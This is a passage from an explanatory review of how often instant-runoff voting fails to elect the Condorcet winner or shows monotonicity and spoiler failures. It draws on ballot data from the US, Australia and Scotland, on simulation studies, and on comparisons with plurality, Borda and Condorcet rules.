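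In *The Frequency of Cycles and Condorcet Inconsistency with IRV*, Song (2021) found the same pattern in an earlier version of the American data. All 172 elections, the latest from November 2020, had a Condorcet winner, and IRV rejected only Burlington's. Song also turned 811 German opinion surveys into mock elections by ranking politicians by the scores respondents gave them. IRV rejected the Condorcet winner in 19 of the 806 surveys that had one, or 2.4 percent. The American rate of 1 in 172 is much lower, but the count is so small that its interval reaches 3.2 percent. The surveys are also a poor imitation of an election, because they covered 11 politicians on average, many of whom would never have run against each other.

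In one of the 19 surveys, from April 1987, IRV eliminated the Condorcet winner before the count reached the last three candidates, so testing only those three would have missed the failure.

Calia and colleagues report a higher rate of Condorcet failures than the other American studies. They found a Condorcet winner in 99.6 percent of the 452 elections they class as political, and IRV elected that candidate in 98.4 percent of those cases. These percentages imply seven failures in 450 elections, or 1.6 percent, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.2 percent. That rate is compatible with the 1.1 percent from the 182 elections, but it is surprising because Todd and Volić discuss only two failures in a larger collection.

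The paper describes Burlington but does not list the other six elections, so readers cannot check them against the known cases. The sample includes elections outside the United States and what the paper calls "various Vermont precincts." If some of those precincts belong to the same election, the analysis could have counted one failure several times. Until someone identifies the seven elections, the figure is weaker evidence than a smaller count that readers can verify.

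The same study found a spoiler in 5 of 444 elections, or 1.1 percent. It removed only one losing candidate at a time, while Graham-Squire and McCune, who also removed larger sets, found a similar rate of 1.6 percent. If each voter had cast a single vote for their first preference, 29 of the 444 elections would have had a spoiler.

### Moab and the elections since 2024

The American elections in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* include another in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner, the 2021 city council race in Moab, Utah. The paper calls it a center squeeze. The IRV winner also had the fewest first- and second-place rankings combined among the final three candidates.

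Moab was filling more than one seat, so the Condorcet winner could lose the count for one seat and still join the council. The harm is therefore different from that in Burlington, where only one person could be mayor. Parties and voters may also behave differently when several seats are available. Moab is an example of IRV eliminating a widely acceptable candidate, but it doesn't belong in a failure rate for single-winner elections.

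Todd and Volić's American data end in 2024, before New York's 2025 primaries and Alaska's 2026 elections. The published totals are enough to answer most of the questions about Alaska's three main statewide races in 2026. Peltola won the Senate seat and Kreiss-Tomkins won the governorship, each with a majority of first preferences, so neither race can contain any of the seven failures.

In the US House race, the minor candidates (everyone except Begich and Hill) had too few first preferences for a monotonicity or no-show failure among the last three. Even if all the other minor candidates' supporters had ranked one of them above Begich, that candidate would have beaten Begich head-to-head only if at least 88 percent of Hill's supporters had done the same. That is very unlikely because many Alaskans ranked only one candidate. The race almost certainly had no failure except a majority failure.

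New York's 2025 primaries need further testing. Mamdani beat Cuomo by a wide margin, but that doesn't show how he would have done head-to-head against the candidates eliminated earlier.

### State and local elections in Australia

Australia has used IRV far longer than American cities have, but researchers have had fewer complete sets of ballots from there. *Finding Condorcet*, an article by the legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos, covers almost 200 IRV elections from outside the United States. According to the abstract he posted on Election Law Blog, a Condorcet winner almost always existed and IRV almost always elected that candidate. He reaches the same conclusion from a review of the American studies. The abstract gives no exact counts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate or confidence interval from it.

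His collection has since grown. He gave Todd and Volić data from 328 Australian elections, and they found a Condorcet winner in every one. If 1 in 100 such elections had a cycle, a sample of 328 would have none about 4 percent of the time, so the true rate is probably lower.

Most of the collection probably consists of elections to state parliaments, though descriptions of it differ. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* uses 325 of the elections and describes them as mainly local elections in New South Wales. Todd and Volić list New South Wales mayoral elections from 2021, elections to that state's parliament from 2015 to 2023, and elections to Victoria's parliament from 2018 to 2022. New South Wales has 93 lower-house seats, so its three general elections in those years could supply 279 of the 328 elections. The average of 48,475 voters per election also fits a state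 seat better than a small town's mayoral race.

In *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections*, Blom, Stuckey and colleagues used ballots from the New South Wales lower-house elections of 2015 and 2019. They wanted to test methods of checking results on real elections without a Condorcet winner, but had trouble finding any. Every New South Wales election they used had a Condorcet winner. Much of Stephanopoulos's collection comes from the same state and years, so the finding confirms his data but adds little new evidence.

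These studies identify one Condorcet failure, the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Sydney. It turned up in a search for elections where IRV chose the candidate with the lowest score among the last three. The search gave two points for each first place on a ballot and one for each second place, and treated any candidate left off a ballot as if ranked second. A Condorcet failure can occur without such a winner, so the search could have missed others. If Hunters Hill is the only one among the 325 elections, the rate is 0.3 percent, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.7 percent.

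The same search flagged the New South Wales seat of Lismore in 2015, where IRV elected the Condorcet winner by a small true margin. A search for low-scoring winners can therefore flag an election that was merely close.

These elections also provide little evidence about IRV with complete rankings, because many ballots were partial in all but a few elections in Victoria.

### What the federal totals reveal

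Ballots for Australia's House of Representatives would be excellent test data because they rank every candidate, but the Australian Electoral Commission publishes only the totals after each elimination. For the last three candidates, again called W, R and E, the final round shows how W did against R. The commission also publishes a count between Labor and the Liberal-National Coalition in every seat, but how useful that count is depends on where the major parties finished.

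- If W and E come from the major parties, the count gives W's result against E. Together with the final round, this shows whether W was the Condorcet winner among the three.
- If R and E come from the major parties, the count gives R's result against E, which helps to test for a downward failure.
- If W and R come from the major parties, the count repeats the final round.

When W's result against E is missing, the totals still limit what it could have been. E beats W only if E's votes plus those of R's supporters who prefer E make up more than half of all ballots. If R has 38 percent, W has 33 percent and E has 29 percent, E would need more than 21 of R's 38 points, or just over 55 percent of R's voters. Seats where R's party finished third can show whether its voters usually prefer E's party to W's.

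In the Brisbane seat of Griffith, Labor finished third in 2022, and the Greens beat the Liberal National Party with about 60 percent in the final round. In 2025, the Liberal National Party finished third, and Labor beat the Greens, also with about 60 percent. The Greens' share of first preferences fell by only a few points between the two elections. The change in which party finished third mattered far more, because most Liberal National voters ranked Labor above the Greens in 2025.

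If they had the same preference in 2022, Labor would probably have beaten the Greens head-to-head then too. Labor would also have beaten the Liberal National Party, because Greens voters strongly prefer Labor. The 2022 result was therefore probably a Condorcet failure, with Labor squeezed between a party to its left and one to its right. The 2022 ballots could confirm this, but without ballot records, neither this seat nor any other federal seat where the same thing happened can be counted in a failure rate.

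Published counts can come closer to proving a downward failure. In the 2009 by-election for the South Australian state seat of Frome, the independent Geoff Brock finished 30 votes ahead of Labor in the round that decided second place, then beat the Liberal candidate on Labor preferences. If a few dozen Liberal voters had put Labor first, Brock would have been eliminated, and the Liberal would have faced Labor and could have won. The Liberal candidate may have lost because he had slightly too many votes.

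### Scottish council elections

Scotland provides the largest set of complete ballots, with 1,128 local elections from 2007 to 2022. Todd and Volić examined 1,070 of them and found that 14, or 1.3 percent, had no Condorcet winner. The rate was 0.4 percent in their American collection and zero in their Australian one.

These elections are weak evidence about IRV because almost all of them filled several seats. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (Brubach, Jones and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of seats in each of the 1,128 elections.

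| Seats to fill | Elections |
|---|---|
| One | 58 |
| Two | 5 |
| Three | 554 |
| Four | 508 |
| Five | 3 |

Scotland fills several seats at once by the single transferable vote, in which a candidate wins by reaching a quota. With 4,000 ballots and three seats, the quota is 1,001 votes, just over a quarter. A candidate who could never win a majority can therefore win a seat, and a large party has reason to run two or three candidates. This spreads out first preferences. According to *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, only 13 of the Scottish elections had a candidate with a first-round majority.

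Voters also have different incentives in multi-seat and single-seat elections. Someone whose favorite has 26 percent of the vote in a three-seat ward has no need to compromise, because that candidate is about to win a seat. In a single-seat race, the same voter might rank a stronger candidate first. The Scottish ballots come from multi-seat elections, so applying IRV to them assumes that people would have voted the same way in a single-seat race. For this reason, Brubach and colleagues warn that their conclusions apply mainly to other proportional methods.

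*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* applies IRV to the Scottish ballots, fills in missing rankings, and counts the elections in which the winner had the most last places among the final three candidates. There were 101 such elections out of 1,128, but only 38 when the researchers kept just the strongest candidate from each party. Much of the IRV winners' apparent weakness came from parties nominating several candidates, which they would have little reason to do for a single seat.

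The published failures in these elections also occurred under a different counting method, the single transferable vote. Brubach and colleagues found that removing one losing candidate would have changed the set of winners in 49 of the 999 multi-seat elections where this was possible, or 4.9 percent. This is about three times the American spoiler rate for IRV, but the single transferable vote has sources of spoilers that IRV lacks. Candidates who exceed the quota pass on their surplus votes, and removing a loser can change the quota because ballots that rank only that loser drop out of the count.

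Brubach and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that eliminates the last-placed candidate until only as many remain as there are seats. It uses no quota and transfers no surplus, so it works like IRV stopped early. It had spoilers in 6 of the 999 elections, so most of the 49 cases are due more to quotas and surplus transfers than to eliminating candidates one at a time. The 6 can't be used as a spoiler rate for IRV either, because stopping with three or four candidates left skips the final rounds, where center squeezes usually occur.

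Graham-Squire and McCune's program found 21 upward monotonicity failures in 1,079 Scottish elections, a rate of 1.9 percent. This is close to the American rate of 1.6 percent, but most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The 58 single-seat elections are the useful part of the Scottish data, because with only one seat to fill, the count is IRV and voters know that only one candidate can win. They include by-elections, which councils hold when a seat falls vacant, such as the 2017 contest in Perth City South, where extra support could have made the winner lose. A sample this small can rule out only high failure rates. Even if IRV had elected the Condorcet winner in all 58, the interval for the failure rate would reach 6 percent.

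## Why models predict more failures than ballots show

Graham-Squire and McCune found upward monotonicity failures in 1.6 percent of American elections that went to a second round. In simulated elections, the rate ranges from under 1 percent to 51 percent. Much of the difference comes from how often three candidates are close, which in a simulation depends on how researchers build the model.

### Random rankings, random profiles and political maps

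In the simplest model, called impartial culture, each voter picks one of the six possible rankings of three candidates at random, with equal probability. In a large electorate, each ranking gets almost exactly a sixth of the ballots, so every election is nearly a three-way tie. Miller quotes simulations in which 12.2 percent of such elections have an upward failure and 5 percent a downward failure.

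The impartial anonymous culture model treats every possible set of totals for the six rankings as equally likely. It produces both landslides and close races, and the rates fall to 4.5 percent for upward failures and 2 percent for downward failures.

McCune and Wilson use a family of models that includes both. One setting controls how similar the six totals tend to be. At a setting of 1, which gives impartial anonymous culture, 44 percent of elections have no first-round majority. That share rises to 98 percent at 10 and falls to 3.5 percent at 0.1. The setting therefore largely determines how often a failure is possible.

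Neither random model accounts for candidates' political positions, so a left-wing candidate's supporters are as likely to rank the right-winger second as the centrist. Spatial models correct this by placing voters and candidates on a line or a two-dimensional map and having each voter rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. The results depend on where the researcher places the voters and how the candidates choose their positions.

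### Candidates who move to win votes

In *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting*, Ornstein and Norman (2013) placed 1,001 voters on a two-dimensional map. Three candidates started at random positions and took small steps whenever a poll showed that moving would gain them first preferences. Ornstein and Norman simulated 5,000 elections for each type of electorate and length of campaign.

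| Electorate | Upward failures |
|---|---|
| One central cluster | 9% to 12% |
| Two equal camps | 9% to 12% |
| Two camps, one 1.5 times the size of the other | About 50% in long campaigns |
| Three large camps and two small ones | As low as 0.7% |

With unequal camps, two candidates usually split the larger camp with about 30 percent of the vote each, and the third has the remaining 40 percent. IRV eliminates one of the two, and the other wins. Because the two are evenly matched, the eliminated candidate is the Condorcet winner about half the time. With equal camps, the two candidates who share a camp get about 25 percent each, so the last-placed candidate rarely has the quarter of first preferences that an upward failure requires.

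Among competitive elections, in which the last-placed candidate has at least a quarter of first preferences, Ornstein and Norman found upward failures at least 15 percent of the time in every version of their model. They present this as a lower bound and a testable prediction, but it is only the lowest rate among the settings they tried. In the model, all voters rank every candidate and candidates seek only first preferences, although second preferences can also win an IRV election.

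Cycles occurred in at most 0.4 percent of the simulated elections. Nearly all of the upward failures were therefore also Condorcet failures.

### Rates rise as three candidates draw level

For complete ballots, Miller's conditions imply that the rate of upward failures equals the share of elections that are competitive multiplied by the share of competitive elections in which the last-placed candidate would beat the winner head-to-head.

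Miller generated three samples of 256,000 random profiles each. Every candidate averaged a third of first preferences, and only the spread around that average differed between samples. He also used results from English general elections, which the table compares with the two random models.

| Elections | Competitive | Upward failures among competitive elections | Upward failures among all elections |
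|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Nearly 100% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 13.3% | 34% | 4.5% |
| Miller, least variation | 98.2% | 31.8% | 31.2% |
| Miller, medium variation | 69.0% | 23.8% | 16.4% |
| Miller, most variation | 48.3% | 21.2% | 10.2% |
| English constituencies | 4.2% | 33.0% | 1.4% |

The overall rates differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly because of the first column. When Miller sorted his random elections by the last-placed candidate's share, the three samples gave nearly the same results. When that share was just over a quarter, 10 to 15 percent of elections had an upward failure. In the closest races, about 45 percent did. Downward failures first appeared at a share of about 20 percent and occurred in about 15 percent of the closest races. More than half of the closest races had at least one kind of failure.

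The rise follows from arithmetic. Suppose the winner has 40 percent of first preferences, the runner-up 34 and the last-placed candidate 26. To beat the winner head-to-head, the last-placed candidate needs about 71 percent of the runner-up's voters (24 of 34 percentage points). If the three have 34, 33.5 and 32.5 percent, that share falls to about 52 percent.

#### English constituencies

To get more realistic first preferences, Miller used 2,642 constituency results from the five general elections between 1992 and 2010, when most English seats were contests between Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives. Voters had marked only one name, so Miller estimated their second preferences from national surveys and applied the same percentages in every constituency.

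He found a monotonicity failure of either kind in 1.7 percent of the elections. Among the 112 competitive elections, the rate was 40 percent, and it mostly rose as the races got closer.

| Last-placed candidate's share | Elections | With a monotonicity failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35 | 29% |
| 26% | 32 | 28% |
| 27% | 19 | 47% |
| 28% | 12 | 50% |
| 29% to 30% | 11 | 82% |
| 31% to 33% | 3 | 67% |

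About 60 percent of the English elections had a first-round majority. About 4.3 percent of the rest had a monotonicity failure. Graham-Squire and McCune found monotonicity failures in 4 of 182 American elections without a first-round majority, or 2.2 percent (95 percent interval 0.6 to 5.5 percent). Most of the gap between models and ballots therefore disappears when a model starts from real first preferences. Miller also cites a statistical model fitted to actual elections, in which only about 1 percent of elections had a failure.

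The English rates still depend on the estimated second preferences. The failure rate in competitive elections would have been 51 percent if every voter had ranked the parties along a left-right line, and 13 percent if second preferences had been random. The first preferences are also uncertain, because single-choice voting encourages supporters of a third party to vote for one of the top two. Under IRV, some of these voters would probably have ranked the third party first, making more seats competitive.

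### Close races in recorded ballots

Recorded ballots provide a rough check on both parts of the calculation. In 30 of McCune and Wilson's 416 real elections, the ballots could be divided into two parts so that the last-placed of the final three candidates won both. That candidate always had at least 26.9 percent of first preferences, so at least 7.2 percent of the elections were competitive. This is more than in England and about half the rate under impartial anonymous culture.

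Four elections in collections of this kind have a documented upward failure: Burlington, Minneapolis's Ward 2, Alaska in August 2022, and the Perth City South by-election. Oakland's 2022 school board race, whose last-placed candidate would have beaten the winner, is probably a fifth. Five failures in 30 competitive elections would be 17 percent, close to Ornstein and Norman's minimum of 15 percent and about half of Miller's English rate. The true rate could be lower, because 30 is a minimum count of competitive elections, or higher, because some failures may be undiscovered. Even if both counts are exact, the confidence interval runs from 6 to 35 percent, so chance could explain the difference from Miller's rate.

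McCune and Wilson also describe an earlier test in which researchers took a smaller collection of American elections and resampled each election's ballots 10,000 times. Only five elections produced a spoiler in any resample. Small changes in who voted would therefore not have created a spoiler in most of the others.

### Can the weakest candidate win?

*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* applies the same test to models and real ballots. IRV cannot elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison, so the study uses other definitions of "weakest," including the most last-place rankings and the lowest Borda score. With three candidates, the Borda score gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place.

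Each spatial model simulates 100,000 elections with 4,001 voters. In the polarized versions, voters cluster around −1 and 1 on each dimension. The table shows results for clusters with a standard deviation of 0.5. The figures for real elections come from the ballots with missing rankings filled in.

| | Winner had the lowest Borda score | Winner had the most last places |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 2.81% | 7.18% |
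| Impartial anonymous culture | 1.78% | 6.38% |
| Line, one central cluster | 1.74% | 0% |
| Line, two equal clusters | 8.86% | 0% |
| Line, clusters split 60 to 40 | 1.68% | 0% |
| Map, one central cluster | 0.33% | 1.27% |
| Map, two equal clusters on each dimension | 12.08% | 8.53% |
| 401 American elections | 0.25% | 2.74% |
| 325 Australian elections | 0.31% | 5.85% |

The models mostly predict that the candidate with the lowest Borda score wins more often than the ballots show. This happened in two of 726 elections, one American and one Australian, or 0.28 percent. The interval around that rate reaches only about 1 percent, so chance can't explain why it is below the 1.78 percent predicted under impartial anonymous culture.

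Random models predict that IRV elects the candidate with the most last places at close to the Australian rate, while line models predict that it never does. With three candidates on a line, no voter ranks the middle one last, so one of the other two is the last choice of a majority. That candidate loses every head-to-head comparison, so IRV can't elect them. Real voters don't all agree on one left-right order, so a line model can also predict too few failures.

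#### What one-candidate ballots do to the results

The researchers reran the spatial models, giving each voter a 35 percent chance of ranking only one candidate, which is about the typical rate in American elections. They gave unranked candidates half a point each. In the most polarized model in the table, the candidate with the lowest Borda score won 0.3 percent of the time, down from 12.08 percent.

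Partial ballots made IRV look better by a measure based on rankings, but the winners were often farther from the voters. In a simulation, researchers know every voter's position, so they can find the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters. That candidate won 2.7 percent of the elections with complete ballots and 21.2 percent when some voters ranked only one candidate. Real ballots don't record these distances, so they can't show this effect. The simulated voters truncated their ballots at random, though, and real voters may do so for reasons that change the result.

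### The dispute over polarization

Many reformers hope that IRV will reduce political extremism. *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) models an election with a centrist at the median voter's position and two rivals, one chosen at random from voters on the left and the other from voters on the right. A voter on the right ranks the right-wing candidate first if the voter is closer to that candidate than to the centrist. The centrist would beat either rival head-to-head, and so wins unless eliminated in the first round.

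Polarization has two opposite effects in this model. As voters move away from the center, fewer of them rank the centrist first. But more extreme voters also produce more extreme candidates, which leaves the centrist closest to more voters. The centrist gains if only people who are already extreme move outward, but loses votes if everyone on both sides does, and the chance of winning can then fall to zero. Atkinson and Ganz think the second case is closer to American politics. A centrist who can change position does better, but must move farther from the center as polarization grows.

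#### The survey simulations

*Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) simulated elections in every state using a national survey of more than 50,000 people. IRV winners tended to be farther from the state's median voter than winners under other ranked methods, including those that elect the Condorcet winner. The difference was largest in the most polarized states.

*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* simulates elections by placing voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5 according to how strongly they identify with a party, then choosing four of them at random as the candidates. Every voter knows exactly where the candidates stand and ranks all four.

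*Candidate Moderation* changed these assumptions. It placed voters by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, since a strong Democrat isn't necessarily on the far left. In one version, voters left any candidate more than 0.26 away off their ballots, a cutoff that produces about as many one-candidate ballots as real American elections have. Another version added voters who stay home if no candidate is within 0.14 of them and voters who misjudge candidates' positions by up to 0.14. The table gives the average distance between the winner and the median voter in four-candidate elections with polarized voters, across all states.

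| Voters' behavior | IRV winner | Condorcet winner | IRV winner farther by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote, rank everyone and know the positions | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
| Some leave off distant candidates | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
| Some also stay home or misjudge positions | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

When voters leave distant candidates unranked, the average IRV winner is nearly as close to the center as the average Condorcet winner. This is because the Condorcet winner moves much farther from the center, while the IRV winner moves only slightly farther. With rankings missing, the Condorcet winner calculated from the ballots is no longer reliably the candidate nearest the median voter.

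Voting methods with similar averages can also elect different people. In one set of simulated Michigan elections, the two methods' winners were about equally far from the median voter on average, but the methods chose different winners in about 35 percent of the elections.

The result depends on why voters leave candidates off. When they did so at random, a larger gap remained in many states. McCune and colleagues point out that the distance cutoff can also be unrealistic, since a far-left voter might rank a moderate conservative to keep an extreme one out of office. The original simulations might be more accurate if people ranked more candidates under a Condorcet method, but the researchers doubt they would, because many IRV voters submit short ballots despite having no real incentive to do so. Candidates might also encourage short ballots, as Palin did in Alaska, although only 36 percent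 of her supporters complied.

Both studies choose candidates at random from the voters. Real candidates need money, a party and a reason to think they can win, so races among four random voters are probably more evenly matched than most real elections. The simulations are therefore better for comparing voting methods than for predicting how often IRV will fail.

### Which explanations have evidence?

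The best-supported explanation is that close three-way races are rare, with evidence from both Miller's samples and recorded ballots. It is still unclear why they are rare.

Parties and primaries may reduce the number of candidates. A party that nominates one person avoids having two similar candidates divide its first preferences, and single-choice voting discourages third candidates from running, which Miller gives as part of the reason so few English seats were competitive. A smaller field may also have mattered in Alaska, where Begich won in 2024 without Palin on the ballot. But one state's experience can't separate the effect of the field from other changes, and none of these simulations compares otherwise similar elections with and without primaries.

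Voters and candidates may also adapt, though not always in ways that prevent failures. In Ornstein and Norman's model, longer campaigns made competitive races more common when voters formed one central cluster or two camps, because candidates moved toward the same voters. Longer campaigns made such races rarer only when voters formed several camps. An abstract for *Politics Transformed?* describes a model in which ranked-choice voting drives candidates' platforms farther apart when voters are less engaged, partisan ties are strong and one candidate has more core supporters than the other. In Alaska, Palin's supporters did not switch to Begich in noticeable numbers for the November 2022 rerun.

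Simulations detect fewer failures when voters rank only some of the candidates, so some failures may also go undetected in real ballot records. Nobody knows how many, because every method of filling in the missing rankings assumes something about the voters who left them out.

Voters may also leave candidates off their ballots because they have no preference between them, in which case there may be no failure to detect. If a runner-up's supporters don't care which of the other two wins, the last-placed candidate has no hidden majority over the winner. The ballots look the same whether voters had no preference or didn't record one, so telling the two apart requires asking voters about the candidates they left off.

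### If strong third candidates become common

IRV is supposed to let people support a third candidate without wasting their vote. If it succeeds, more races should have three strong candidates, and Miller points out that these races are the most likely to have a monotonicity failure. Today's low failure rates partly reflect elections in which two candidates dominate, so they may rise if voters and candidates respond to IRV as reformers hope.

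French presidential elections are a comparison case because they often have several strong candidates and send the top two to a runoff. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* cites a study that combined election results with estimated preferences and concluded that 20 percent of past French presidential elections probably had a monotonicity failure. France has held only 11 direct presidential elections since 1965, so the estimate covers very few cases.

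The effect of a strong third candidate depends on where that candidate stands. Miller simulated voters on a left-right line with one candidate who was usually weaker than the other two. Upward failures occurred in 80.5 percent of competitive elections when the weaker candidate was in the center and in 9.5 percent when that candidate was at one end. In another simulation, two similar candidates faced a strong opponent with separate supporters, and the rate was 29 percent. IRV prevented the similar candidates from handing the opponent a victory, but it could still eliminate whichever of them more voters preferred.

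If the share of competitive elections rose from the English figure of 4 percent to 25 percent, and 40 percent of them still had a monotonicity failure, the overall rate would rise from about 1.7 to 10 percent. Recorded ballots suggest that upward failures alone occur in 17 percent of competitive elections, which would put them in about 4 percent of all elections. The rate could be much higher if the new contenders were mostly centrists between two strong parties, because the center candidate would be eliminated first in most close races.

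## How instant runoff compares with other voting rules

IRV's failures are a reason to replace it only if another rule does better. The choice of rule can change the winner. The table shows who wins under five rules, using the ballots for the last three candidates in Burlington's 2009 mayoral election. Each of the three wins under at least one rule.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Burlington, 2009 |
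|---|---|---|
| Single-choice voting, or plurality | Most first preferences | Wright, with 3,297 |
| Two-round runoff | The top two on first preferences meet in a second vote | Kiss, 4,314 to 4,064 |
| Instant runoff | Last-placed candidate goes out, ballots transfer | Kiss, 4,314 to 4,064 |
| Borda count | Most points, with two for a first place and one for a second | Montroll, with 8,664 to Kiss's 7,791 and Wright's 7,732 |
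| Condorcet method | Wins every head-to-head comparison, with a further rule for cycles | Montroll |

Single-choice voting would have elected Wright, who lost to both rivals head-to-head. IRV avoided that result but still eliminated Montroll. A two-round runoff picks its finalists by first preferences alone, so with three candidates it eliminates the same person as IRV.

### How often the rules disagree

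Elections like Burlington's are unusual. Calia and colleagues compared five rules on 452 political elections, and all five elected the same person in 88.1 percent of them. The rules were single-choice voting, IRV, the Borda count, Condorcet's method and Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest Borda points. The table shows the share of elections in which each rule failed to elect the Condorcet winner, and the share with a spoiler in a similar collection of 444 elections.

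| Rule | Rejected the Condorcet winner | Had a spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Single-choice voting | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Baldwin's method | 5.8% | 0% |
| Borda count | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Instant runoff | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Single-choice voting failed to elect the Condorcet winner about 33 times, and IRV failed to do so about 7 times. The collection may count some elections more than once, but that would affect every rule.

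Baldwin's method had no spoilers but rejected the Condorcet winner in about 26 elections, so a rule that does well on one test may do badly on another. Baldwin's method always elects the Condorcet winner when every voter ranks every candidate, but it may not when voters leave candidates off. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, James Bray led on first preferences and beat every rival head-to-head, and IRV elected him. The Borda count and Baldwin's method would both have elected another candidate, who had 39,518 Borda points to Bray's 39,424. Candidates got no points from ballots that left them off, and Bray appeared on 204 fewer ballots than this candidate.

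McCune and McCune compared seven methods on more than 200 American elections and concluded that the choice of method matters less often than much of the theoretical literature suggests. But *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* reports that the two methods that agreed least, single-choice voting and one version of the Borda count, elected the same person only about 76 percent of the time.

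These averages include landslides, in which every reasonable rule elects the same person. Calia and colleagues measured how close each election was by comparing the top two Borda scores. IRV and Baldwin's method disagreed in 25 of 430 elections, most of which were among the closest. IRV and single-choice voting agreed in 79.7 percent of 69 elections held by trade unions and similar organizations, compared with 93.1 percent of the political elections. Calia and colleagues suspect that the political collection contains more one-sided races. IRV still elected the Condorcet winner in 65 of the 66 union elections that had one, so its advantage over single-choice voting was larger there.

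### The largest comparison

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy compared voting rules on about 4,000 ranked elections. About 2,000 of these were political, with 567 from the United States, 327 from Australia and 1,128 from Scotland. It also simulated 60 million elections based on a national survey. It tested for spoilers, and its data site, *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, defines the other main tests.

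- Clone: the researchers add a copy of a leading candidate and place the copy above the original on a chosen share of ballots, from 0 to 50 percent. A rule fails if the result changes.
- Fringe winner: the winner's Borda score is below a chosen percentage of the highest Borda score. The researchers tried nine percentages.
- Strategy: everyone who prefers a certain loser to the winner uses the same tactic, and the loser wins. The tactics include moving the loser to first place, leaving candidates off, and burying, which means ranking the winner last. The site also tests whether the original winner's supporters could win the seat back with the same tactic.

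The researchers found that IRV and Condorcet methods did best and nearly always elected the same person. Three of them report in an article for general readers, Good Good Good's *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections*, that single-choice voting had a spoiler up to 15 times as often as IRV and was 50 percent more likely to elect an extreme candidate. They also report that IRV elected "strong" candidates, meaning those with many first preferences and broad support, up to 18 times as often as single-choice voting.

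These "up to" ratios are the largest the researchers found, and they are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. More than half of the political elections are from Scotland, where parties often run several candidates, so single-choice voting probably looks worse than it would in a single-seat race. In the collection that Calia and colleagues used, single-choice voting had about six times as many spoilers as IRV.

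#### Tests that favor a rule

The clone test shows a weakness of single-choice voting, where a candidate can lose because a similar candidate also runs. If a copy of Wright had run in Burlington and taken a tenth of his first preferences, Wright would have had 2,967 votes under single-choice voting, 15 fewer than Kiss. Under IRV, the copy's votes would have gone back to Wright and the result would have stayed the same.

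The Borda count has the opposite problem, because a copy can help the original. Suppose 60 voters rank A above B and 40 rank B above A. A wins. Then B's party adds a copy that every voter ranks just below B. A gets two points from each of the 60 voters, 120 in total. B gets one point from each of those voters and two from each of the other 40, 140 in total. B wins, although 60 percent of voters rank A first.

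IRV passes this test almost by definition. Delemazure lists it among the few rules that exact clones cannot affect, along with the Condorcet methods ranked pairs and Schulze's rule. We therefore learn little from a good score about how IRV treats candidates who are similar but not identical, such as Begich and Palin.

Other tests favor other rules by definition. The Borda winner can't be a fringe winner, because the test measures fringe status in Borda points. Condorcet methods can't fail a test of whether the Condorcet winner wins. When a Condorcet winner exists, IRV and Condorcet methods disagree only if IRV fails to elect that candidate. The finding that they nearly always agree therefore follows from IRV's low rate of Condorcet failures and isn't separate evidence for IRV.

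The Institute says that Condorcet methods may look slightly better than IRV in its simulated elections, but that IRV has logistical and practical advantages. McCormick (2025), in *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*, reports that Condorcet methods were best at resisting spoilers and avoiding fringe winners, while IRV earned praise for its simplicity and its use in real elections. The Institute therefore prefers IRV for practical reasons, although the test scores alone would favor Condorcet methods.

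### Simulations that put IRV near the bottom

In *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) simulated more than half a million US Senate elections for the research firm Mathematica, using national survey data. They scored eight voting rules on resistance to spoilers and on whether the winners were centrist, representative and preferred by a majority. They varied party loyalty, polarization, the type of primary, the number of candidates and how many candidates voters ranked. Condorcet methods did much better than the other rules and performed similarly to one another. IRV and single-choice voting came last on every measure.

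Zhang and colleagues and the Institute may both be right. Recorded elections rarely have three strong candidates, and when only two are strong, IRV and Condorcet methods nearly always elect the same person. The measures also favor Condorcet methods, because a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival scores well on majority preference by definition and tends to be near the center.

Zhang and colleagues found that Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, was the only one of the eight rules robust to spoilers. That can't hold for every election under the definition of a spoiler used for Burlington and Alaska, because any rule that settles two-candidate races by majority will have a spoiler in a cycle like the one in Minneapolis's Ward 2.

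In the simulations in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, Condorcet methods lost most of their advantage over instant runoff in electing moderates when voters left distant candidates off their ballots. The Borda count and Bucklin voting then sometimes elected more moderate winners than Condorcet methods did. Bucklin voting counts first preferences and, if nobody has a majority, adds second preferences, then third, until someone does.

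The advantage also depended on the state. In four-candidate races with complete ballots and polarized voters, the average IRV winner was 41 percent farther from the median voter than the Condorcet winner in Michigan, but only 14 percent farther in Vermont. The gap was widest in states with two evenly matched, widely separated camps.

*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* compared how often each rule elected the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters. Single-choice voting elected that candidate much more often than IRV, while Condorcet methods usually did so slightly less often than IRV. The gap between IRV and Condorcet methods was substantial only in highly polarized electorates, and it mostly closed when some voters ranked only one candidate.

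### Ballots cast under one rule and counted under another

The comparisons based on recorded public elections use other rules to recount ballots cast under IRV or Scotland's multi-seat version of it. But voters and candidates would behave differently if the rule changed.

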